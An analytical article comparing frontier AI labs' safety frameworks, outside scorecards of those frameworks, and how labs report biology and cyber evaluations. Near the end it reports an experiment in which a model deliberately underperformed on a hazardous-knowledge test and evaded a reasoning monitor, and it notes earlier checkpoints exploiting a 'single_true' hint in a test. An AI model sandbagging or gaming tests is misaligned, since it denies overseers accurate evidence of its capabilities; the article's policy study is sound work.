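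Anterola and colleagues start their estimate from an outside figure of about $500 billion for the yearly global cost of cybercrime, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, and starting from that figure could make the estimate about 30 times lower. Anterola and colleagues assumed the attack volumes, success rates and release factors themselves.

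On those assumptions, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would need safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies roughly $67 billion of added harm a year at full public access. That estimate is far above the $1 billion at which California's law defines damage as catastrophic, but below the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI defines as severe economic harm. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers a year of attacks and California's figure applies to a single incident, but it shows that a shared method would resolve little unless the labs also agreed on what counts as severe.

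The proposed cyber threshold is sensibly based on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, rather than on the dollar figures. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. No model completed the attack before 2026. GPT-5.5 has since done so in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. Testers must fix in advance how much text the model may process, because success rates kept rising with larger budgets and showed no sign of levelling off.

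The proposed rule would let a single lucky run decide the matter, which it was meant to prevent. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the Clopper–Pearson interval the paper uses, one success is always enough. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring a minimum number of completions would fix this. The paper also proposes several higher thresholds, such as unaided attacks on hardened targets, and treats those as the current policy question.

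The method produces no figure for biology because there is too little evidence. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, but biological attacks are so rare that nobody can work out a yearly number of attempts or a success rate from records. Anterola and colleagues use the formula here only to identify what evidence is missing. Google DeepMind's higher biology threshold depends on expected harm, so without that evidence the company has to rely on expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed it.

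For AI research, the paper drops expected harm as its measure, because faster research has no single route to harm but could make many other dangers arrive sooner. It proposes measuring AI progress, establishing the trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. All three labs already have a threshold worded at least partly in terms of the pace of progress, so agreement would probably be easiest here. However, the test can only detect an acceleration that has already begun. OpenAI calls its version a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a test of what the model can do.

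### What labs promise to do at a threshold

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind promises to bring the risk to an "acceptable level". Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. None of the three says how small the risk must be or how sure the company must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. The same objection applies to Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

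The labs differ more on when safeguards must be in place. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company, so internal use and further training can continue without them. For AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use. OpenAI requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cyber capability, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development.

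Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for biology, and to extend them to more uses if a model reaches the higher threshold. At its AI research threshold, it promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems search for signs of trouble, and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. This work is useful, but completing it would not by itself show that the risk is low.

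Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use a scale from the research organisation RAND to describe how well model weights should be protected. Its highest level, 5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. Google DeepMind recommends a strengthened level 2 for its severe misuse thresholds, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for full automation of that research, though it adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4. Anthropic also thinks that fully automated research probably calls for roughly level 4. The two companies therefore largely agree on the security that the most dangerous models need, but both present it as a recommendation for the industry, and neither has promised to provide it alone. OpenAI uses its own standards, and had not specified the one for Critical models when it published its framework.

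At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with rivals, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, argues that readers cannot tell who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. None of the three labs gives an outside evaluator the power to stop a release.

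### Promises to stop, and what rivals do

OpenAI has the firmest rule about stopping development. If a model reaches Critical in any of its three risk domains, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule would let OpenAI end the halt by writing the standard, though a separate clause also requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when it designated Astra Critical in September 2026.

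Google DeepMind's current text has no equivalent. The company makes further development conditional on security, but it can accept less than the recommended security level if, for example, its protections match those that other companies apply to similar models.

All three labs' frameworks let them consider what rivals do. If OpenAI lowers its requirements because of a rival's careless release, it must announce the change and remain more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind has a clause that lets it count the availability of similar, less protected models as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. The clause does not require it to announce this or to remain more protective than the rival, so it is looser than OpenAI's and its use is harder for outsiders to notice.

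In most of its clauses, Anthropic instead promises to do more if certain conditions hold. These clauses apply mainly to models that reach its AI research threshold. Anthropic promises to delay if necessary to match competitors that have all contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it is clearly ahead, until it has a strong argument that it has contained that risk itself. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

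Neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay would apply in a close race with at least one careless competitor, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be safe. People might most want a company to have promised in advance to stop in this situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its clauses do not cover, which leaves the decision to the company at the time.

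### How Anthropic's promise changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy sounded much firmer. Anthropic opened version 2.2 by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But the policy always included an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, although Anthropic also promised to make a case to the US government for regulation.

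Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, removed the general promise. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do, and moved level 4 security into the second group. Anthropic also stopped specifying protections for models two levels beyond its current ones.

The rewrite also changed the thresholds. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of research. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber from the policy, and added the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems. In return, it introduced the risk reports and the Frontier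 Safety Roadmap.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and ambiguous results were not persuasive. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels on its own. Anthropic says it could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

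The argument behind all this is that if Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is plausible, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than whichever company would replace it at the frontier, and any lab could claim that about itself.

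GovAI's authors at first disliked the change but came to support it, with reservations. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a more credible signal of danger than a worrying risk report. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause. They preferred an honest, weaker policy to a strong one that Anthropic would not follow. They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and objected that it would still largely be judging its own work.

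Some people concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In GovAI's summary of the complaint, Anthropic let people believe that its promise to pause was binding and did not correct them. The wording supports the complaint, since version 2.2 had the promise in its opening sentence and the exception in a footnote. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". In defence, Karnofsky points to the warning that the policy had always carried.

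By Anthropic's account, it changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it withdrew its promise to stop before the promise fell due and did not break it. But the reason to make such a promise in advance is that stopping may require a large sacrifice when the time comes, and Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected stopping to require one. The critics are right that the old policy gave less assurance than it seemed to. OpenAI's rule about halting at Critical also gives less assurance than it seems to, because OpenAI is free to rewrite it.

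### Substance, vocabulary and convergence

Two frameworks differ in substance if they would require the labs to respond differently to the same model. By this standard, much of the difference on biology is only in wording. All three labs would have to put strong safeguards in place before releasing a model that could clearly help a student make and spread a known pathogen capable of causing mass casualties. They might disagree about a borderline model, but mainly because the tests are inconclusive.

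The labs promise different responses to cyber capabilities. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, OpenAI must halt development until it has set a suitable standard. In the same case, Google DeepMind must decide whether the expected harm is severe and, if it is, make a safety case before external release, but it can continue training if security is adequate. Anthropic's policy attaches no specific duty to that ability alone. Anthropic may well take precautions anyway, but it has not said in advance what they would be.

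AI research falls somewhere in between, with thresholds that differ more than the responses they trigger. If the pace of progress doubled, Anthropic would have crossed its only threshold, while OpenAI might still be at High. At High, OpenAI specifically requires stronger security. Anthropic's threshold requires the programme of work described above, and a delay only if one of its conditions about competitors applies.

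The frameworks are converging in some respects. Anthropic now treats misaligned models as a risk domain, Meta has added loss of control, and Google DeepMind has set an early threshold for models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* announced Safety & Preparedness Reports, so Anthropic is no longer the only lab in this comparison with a named safety report separate from its system cards. The labs have moved apart on cyber since 2025, because Anthropic removed its unfinished entry while OpenAI kept two thresholds. OpenAI's planned rewrite could narrow or widen that gap.

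The labs have also converged on making their hardest promises depend on what other companies do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and OpenAI reserves the right to adjust if a rival does not adopt them. Current law does little to counter this. As Anterola and colleagues note, California penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for falling below a shared minimum, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

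## What outside scores of the frameworks measure

Most outsiders know the safety frameworks through grades, because few people will read a dozen of them side by side. The most detailed grades come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management for AI. Stelling and colleagues there scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and revised the study in March 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and grades whole companies twice a year. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Both raters put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but neither thinks either company does well.

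### How a policy becomes a percentage

SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. For each criterion, a researcher gives the framework a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework never mentions the subject, and 50% means it gives adequate information but leaves important gaps. SaferAI then weights the marks and adds them up.

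One pair of criteria, for example, measures whether a company covers the risks known from the literature and whether it justifies leaving any out. In the first version of the study, OpenAI got 75% and 50%, an average of about 63%, while Anthropic got 50% and 25%, an average of about 38%. The pair makes up a tenth of the total score, so OpenAI's lead here was worth 2.5 points overall.

The final scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. OpenAI is about a point behind Anthropic. If the researchers had given OpenAI 75% instead of 50% for justifying its exclusions, it would have gained 1.25 points and probably taken first place.

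In the first version of SaferAI's ratings, one researcher scored three of the headings and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the marks, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This makes the marks more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two people scoring separately would agree. SaferAI publishes its reasons, so readers who dispute a mark can at least see where they disagree.

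### The best clause from every company

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matches the best mark any company got on each criterion. The full text puts it at 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic. (The online abstract gives 51% and the first version gave 52%, but the ceilings for the four headings do average 54%.)

The good provisions are spread across different companies' frameworks. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a formal management committee for AI risk and promises yearly external audits. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, and Amazon devotes nearly three pages to its security measures, including the encryption standards.

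Some of the gap between the peer ceiling and the actual scores would appear even if the companies had nothing to learn from one another. Suppose twelve equally good frameworks each got either 25% or 50% on every criterion, at random and with equal probability. Each would average about 37.5%, but the peer ceiling would be almost exactly 50%, because at least one company would nearly always get the higher mark. But many of the real differences are too large for this to explain. For example, G42 got 90% for its risk committee, while nine companies got zero.

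Governance has the highest ceiling, 75%, but a median of 20%. Risk analysis and evaluation has a ceiling of 39% and a median of 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these are two different problems. AI companies could adopt risk committees and internal auditors now, since banks and airlines have long had them. But there may not yet be a good method for setting a numerical limit on the risk from an AI model, and no company has set one as a combination of probability and severity. Nor has any company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed.

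The peer ceiling is therefore good evidence that companies could write stronger frameworks, but much weaker evidence that they could carry them out. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to act on their promises, which makes ambitious promises easier to publish. An audit clause that suits G42 might also be harder to apply at a lab that releases a new model every few weeks.

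### Grades for whole companies

The summer 2026 index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Only one domain concerns safety frameworks. The others cover topics such as test results, whistleblowing, lobbying and military contracts, and one indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute put the grades on a scale from 0 for F to 4.3 for A+, averaged them within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

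Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's score appears as a C in the results table and as a C+ in the text beside it, because 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

Expert reviewers can notice things that a checklist misses, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot trace a company's C back to particular judgements as they can with SaferAI's marks. Reviewers also give some credit in the frameworks domain for things other than a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework but got a D- in that domain, partly because reviewers recognised their dedicated safety teams.

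### Do the two raters agree?

Both raters grade the frameworks of five companies. The table gives SaferAI's order and the institute's grades for the frameworks domain alone.

| Company | SaferAI's order | Institute, winter 2025 | Institute, summer 2026 | Text graded in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | C+ | B- | Version 3.2 and the compliance framework, both newer than the winter text |
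| OpenAI | 2 | C+ | C+ | Version 2, unchanged |
| Meta | 3 | D+ | C- | Version 1.1 and its successor |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | C+ | C | Version 3.1, new |
| xAI | 5 | D+ | D | August 2025 version, unchanged |

The summer grades put the five companies in the same order as SaferAI does, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9, where the 2 comes from two companies each being one place out. Only five of the 120 possible orders match SaferAI's at least this well, so a random order would do so about one time in 24.

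That is some evidence that the raters see the same differences, but it is fragile. The winter grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) have a correlation of only about 0.58 with SaferAI's order, even though the winter reviewers had nearly the same framework versions that SaferAI had scored. By the summer, three of the five companies had new versions, yet the grades agreed more closely with SaferAI's scores for the old ones. Ties explain part of the increase, since the winter reviewers gave three companies the same grade. Even so, if both raters measured the quality of a text precisely, we would expect them to agree more when they had read the same one.

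xAI's grade fell from D+ to D although its framework had not changed. A shift of one step can therefore come from the reviewers alone, perhaps because one of them was new or because their standards had risen. In the summer grades, only one step separates Anthropic from OpenAI, OpenAI from Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind from Meta.

The two sets of grades are not independent either. For the summer edition, the Future of Life Institute took its four headings for frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI supplied, though the institute's reviewers did their own scoring. The institute's evidence sheet for the winter edition also uses SaferAI's terms, such as "Key Risk Indicators". According to Stelling and colleagues, the July 2025 edition had gone further and imported SaferAI's ratings. The correlation of 0.9 mostly shows that two groups using the same headings and overlapping evidence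 reached similar rankings.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, used its own scheme, which also covers much more than frameworks, and produced a different ranking. It gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5% and xAI 3%. Google DeepMind came second because of its scores for safety research and planning. Without those two categories, which make up a fifth of the total, OpenAI would have been ahead of it.

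Investors have a similar problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) compared six ESG raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between pairs. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to measuring the same attributes differently, 38% to covering different attributes and 6% to weighting them differently. SaferAI and the institute shared headings and evidence, which removed much of the scope for such disagreement before any reviewer gave a grade. Raters without shared headings and evidence would probably agree less.

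Berg and colleagues also found that raters' general opinion of a company affects the marks they give it in particular categories. The same could happen in the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic leads five of the six domains. Anthropic may deserve those scores, but reviewers who already think of it as the careful lab may also read its framework more favorably.

### What earns the marks

SaferAI gives a company higher marks the more fully its framework covers a subject. xAI got 50% for its leaders' commitment to safety, the same as Anthropic, partly because xAI wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security". The institute's reviewers, however, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI also got 75% for promising to disclose its risks, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card.

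Both raters want more numerical thresholds, and xAI's framework has one for honesty. The company commits to keeping its model's rate of dishonesty below 50% on a test called MASK, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would stay within the limit. The threshold is easy to check, but it is hard to see what danger it would prevent. According to the institute's winter evidence sheet, xAI had not tied it to any particular safeguard.

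Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more or less than their frameworks promise, and that rating promises could encourage "safetywashing", or looking careful without being so. They reply that commitments are a starting point, and that they give each company specific improvements to make. They also see little reason for a company to keep a good, non-sensitive risk plan to itself. They left out system cards and research papers because large companies publish more of these, and because a paper describes what a company did once without committing it to continue, as a framework does.

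These are good reasons to rate frameworks, but the ratings don't measure what labs do in practice. Google DeepMind got 12% for governance, well below the median, partly because its current text no longer names the councils that oversee safety decisions. The councils may still meet every week. The score is a fair judgement of what the public can check, but not of how Google DeepMind makes decisions.

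Stelling and colleagues suggest that a framework's text may still be informative about practice. Some companies with small safety teams outscore companies with large ones, and a team too weak to shape the public policy may also be too weak to influence decisions. They also suggest that companies make promises more easily when they are under less pressure to keep them. That would produce the same pattern but imply nearly the opposite about practice. Outsiders would have to look at what the companies did to tell which explanation is right.

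A company can also earn marks for a promise it later drops. Anthropic's 50% for its policy on pausing development was the joint highest of the twelve, but it was for version 2.2, whose general promise to pause Anthropic had dropped before the revised study came out. Stelling and colleagues mention the change and praise Anthropic for explaining it, but the score is still for the old text. Neither their study nor the summer index covers Anthropic's current version, 3.4. If GovAI is right to prefer an honest, weaker policy, a scale that gives more marks for firmer promises will sometimes score the worse policy higher.

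### The missing link to incidents

Credit raters can check their grades against later defaults. Neither SaferAI nor the institute has similarly shown that companies with higher framework scores go on to have fewer or milder incidents. Stelling and colleagues propose comparing commitments with practice, using model reports, case studies or interviews. That would be worth doing, but it wouldn't show whether the practices reduce harm.

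The summer index allows a crude test of whether companies with higher framework grades also get higher grades for current harms, a domain that combines safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and reported incidents. Across the nine companies, the two grades are fairly well correlated (a rank correlation of about 0.7), but the three leading companies account for nearly all of this. Among the other six, the correlation is close to zero. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, each got C- for current harms, higher than Meta (D-) and xAI (F), which have one.

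This isn't strong evidence against frameworks, since they mainly address catastrophes and the harms domain mostly covers other things. The three leaders' good results aren't strong evidence for frameworks either. Those companies are also rich, and the same small panel graded both domains, so its general opinion of a company could have raised or lowered both grades.

A better test would fix the scores on one date and count incidents after it. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so its grades don't reflect the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that July. Comparing the grades with those break-ins would make the two best-rated companies look the most dangerous, so the test would also have to adjust for how capable each lab's models are and how hard each lab looks for incidents.

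## What labs report about their tests, and whether the reports can be compared

Biology is the easiest risk domain to compare across system cards, because Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly the same lower threshold for it and use the same set of virology questions. But their published scores don't show which company's model knows more virology, let alone which is more dangerous.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

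OpenAI assumes that a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon lacks mainly laboratory skill, especially the knowledge that people gain by doing the work and seldom write down. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives results for four sets of questions, mostly about troubleshooting experiments.

| Question set | Questions | Experts tested | OpenAI's warning line | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
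|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the sets, the warning line is roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the others. For the tacit knowledge set, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so it also calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as correct. Astra's upper bound is over three of the four lines, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High.

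Whether Astra reaches the line on the tacit knowledge test depends on how its refusals are treated. Its two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60, and the line is at 48. If Astra had guessed at random among the four options each time it refused, it would have scored about 42. If it had done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered, it would have scored about 52. Testing a version of Astra without refusal training could show which side of the line it falls on, and OpenAI used such a version for some of its harder biology tests.

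OpenAI may soon retire two of the three tests that Astra passed, tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols. It thinks they are close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer be used to distinguish between strong models. That would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it didn't. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card why a test would be close to saturation when Astra gets fewer than half of the answers right.

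OpenAI tests for the Critical level with four prediction tasks based on laboratory data. Astra had to predict how well altered virus shells would assemble, how mutations would change a human protein, which animals' receptors bat coronaviruses would use to enter cells, and which mutations would appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolved together. It scored below OpenAI's cutoff on all four. On the coronavirus task, its best score was 0.45 against a cutoff of 0.75. OpenAI calls the cutoffs preliminary and says three were difficult to set. None of the tasks involves designing a dangerous pathogen, so a low score is reassuring only if a model that could design one would also do well on these tasks.

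One of the tests that OpenAI has just retired shows how much a small hint can change such scores. The model saw five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but OpenAI didn't tell it how many would. Some saved versions from earlier in the model's development worked it out from a variable name containing "single_true". With that hint, picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI's warning line was 30%, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, and Astra scored zero. Knowing that only one protein would bind could therefore raise a score by more than the gap between the two models.

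### Anthropic's use of expert exercises

Anthropic calls its lower biology threshold CB-1 and its higher one, for novel weapons, CB-2. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the virology questions as a CB-1 test. For CB-2, Anthropic relies much more on exercises where people try to plan something difficult with the model's help.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of such an exercise from Anthropic's November card. Teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in that time without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

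If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that Mythos 5.2 made the work about seven times faster. But the graders were only estimating what people would have managed without the model, and faster work isn't necessarily successful. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and that some of the teams' problems came from the product and its tools rather than the model's ability, so better tools might have produced better plans.

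Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic doesn't specify this in its policy, where it acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Outsiders therefore can't check the decision against a rule set in advance.

The conclusion also depends on a small number of people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of an earlier card, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the exercises behind that decision, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. If half of all qualified experts would have judged a model dangerous, a randomly chosen panel of three would have a one-in-eight chance of including none of them. The reviewers were also highly concerned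 that Anthropic had not asked any third party to make a preliminary assessment or check its claims about CB-2.

A verdict of "not reached" also does not show which protections a model has. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures against novel weapons with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it had judged that the models had not reached CB-2. The post proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, tied to the specific bottlenecks a model removes. Readers would then at least know why a lab had acted early.

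The next table sets the two labs side by side. The Anthropic column combines several Mythos models released between April and November 2026.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Four sets of laboratory questions and four prediction tasks | Virology questions, longer virology tasks, DNA and protein design, exercises with people |
| Human comparison | Mostly the 80th-percentile expert; a survey of 14 experts informed three of the higher lines | The average expert on the virology questions; graders' estimates of time saved in the November exercise |
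| Elicitation | Various prompts and tools; no stated number of attempts on the question sets | Up to 16 hours with the model in the November exercise, with some trouble from the tools |
| Safeguards during tests | Refusal training on for the questions; results with and without it for three prediction tasks | The November exercise used Mythos, which has looser biology safeguards than Fable |
| Result that would count as crossing | A line for each test, but no stated rule for combining them | No fixed score for CB-2 |
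| Outside testers | SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks | No request for an outside biology assessment of Mythos 5.1, according to the critique above |
| Conclusion | High as a precaution, not Critical | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached |

The row on safeguards matters because a model's score may not reflect what the public can do with it. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, while biomedical researchers have to apply for Mythos. A result for Mythos is therefore evidence of what the model can do, but not of what an ordinary Fable user could get from it.

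The other three labs are harder to place in such a table. Google DeepMind has reported its threshold tests separately from its model cards. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it found that the model was below the lab's biology threshold. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. These grades cover dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials and outside testing, so they are closer to practice than the framework grades are. The institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including no data on AI research, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

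### Five scores on one virology test

The virology questions come from SecureBio, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement in a list and no false ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Astra scored 55.8% if its refusals count as wrong and 63.1% if they count as right, so which model ranks higher depends on how refusals are scored.

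A third method is to leave refusals out. The gap between Astra's two scores implies that it refused about 7.3% of the questions, so its score on the rest was 55.8/92.7, or 60.2%. OpenAI reports that SecureBio also left refusals out when it ran the test, but got 57.8%. SecureBio used a pre-release checkpoint, which might explain the 2.4-point difference, but different prompts or tools might also explain it.

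Chance might also explain the differences in score. On a single pass through 322 questions, randomness in a model's answers can move the score by up to about five points either way. OpenAI doesn't say how many passes it made, but 55.78% of 322 isn't a whole number, so it must have made more than one. Five is the smallest number of full passes that fits both of OpenAI's scores. With five passes, the margin would be about 2.4 points, which is as large as the gap between the scores.

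The labs also compare their models with different levels of expert performance. OpenAI's line of 31% is close to the 80th percentile of the 36 experts, while the summary of Anthropic's card uses the experts' average, 22.1%. Astra's lower score is 1.8 times OpenAI's line, and Mythos Preview's score is 2.6 times the average, although the two scores are less than two percentage points apart.

Whichever method one chooses, both models still score far above the experts, so the test supports treating both as capable of helping with virology, but it can't rank them. Refusals will usually make ranking harder, because models differ so much in how often they refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refused over 90% with the help of safeguards outside the model.

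The choice of test also matters. In SecureBio's tests, Astra set a record on the virology questions, roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and did worse on a third test, WCB (61.6% against 67.6%). A lab that published only one of these results could make its new model look more capable than the last one, about as capable, or less capable.

Private tests are even harder to compare. Both labs use tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs virus shells for gene therapy. OpenAI reports a rank correlation of 0.528 between Astra's predictions and the laboratory results, below its threshold of 0.600. According to the summary of Anthropic's card, Mythos Preview's average performance beat the 75th percentile of a group of top American specialists and nearly matched the leading experts. These results don't show that Mythos Preview is much better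 at biology, because a correlation can't be converted into a percentile without the specialists' own results on the same task.

Low scores can also mislead because a model might underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. The same low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for Astra than for Sol. The experiment isn't evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests, because here it was following instructions.

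### What risk reports add

Besides giving test results in its risk reports, Anthropic has to describe its safeguards and how well they work, assess the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic's reports must also list noteworthy cases in which its practice departed from what the previous report described, review its decisions to use certain models internally, and say which goals in its safety roadmap it missed. This may be the most useful part for someone trying to connect practices with outcomes, since it records when a safeguard changed or lapsed. Anthropic's reports can also record changes in its assessment of risk. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm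 from misalignment as low, having previously rated it very low. The card refers to Anthropic's August risk report for the reason, which was greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic gives no probability for either rating, so outsiders can't tell how much its estimate of the risk rose.

Anthropic may redact a report for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from the public and protecting privacy. It promises to mark each redaction and to try to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees see the full text and could object if the public version were misleading.

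Outside review of an Anthropic report is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the company's AI research threshold and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time, though that review may be private.

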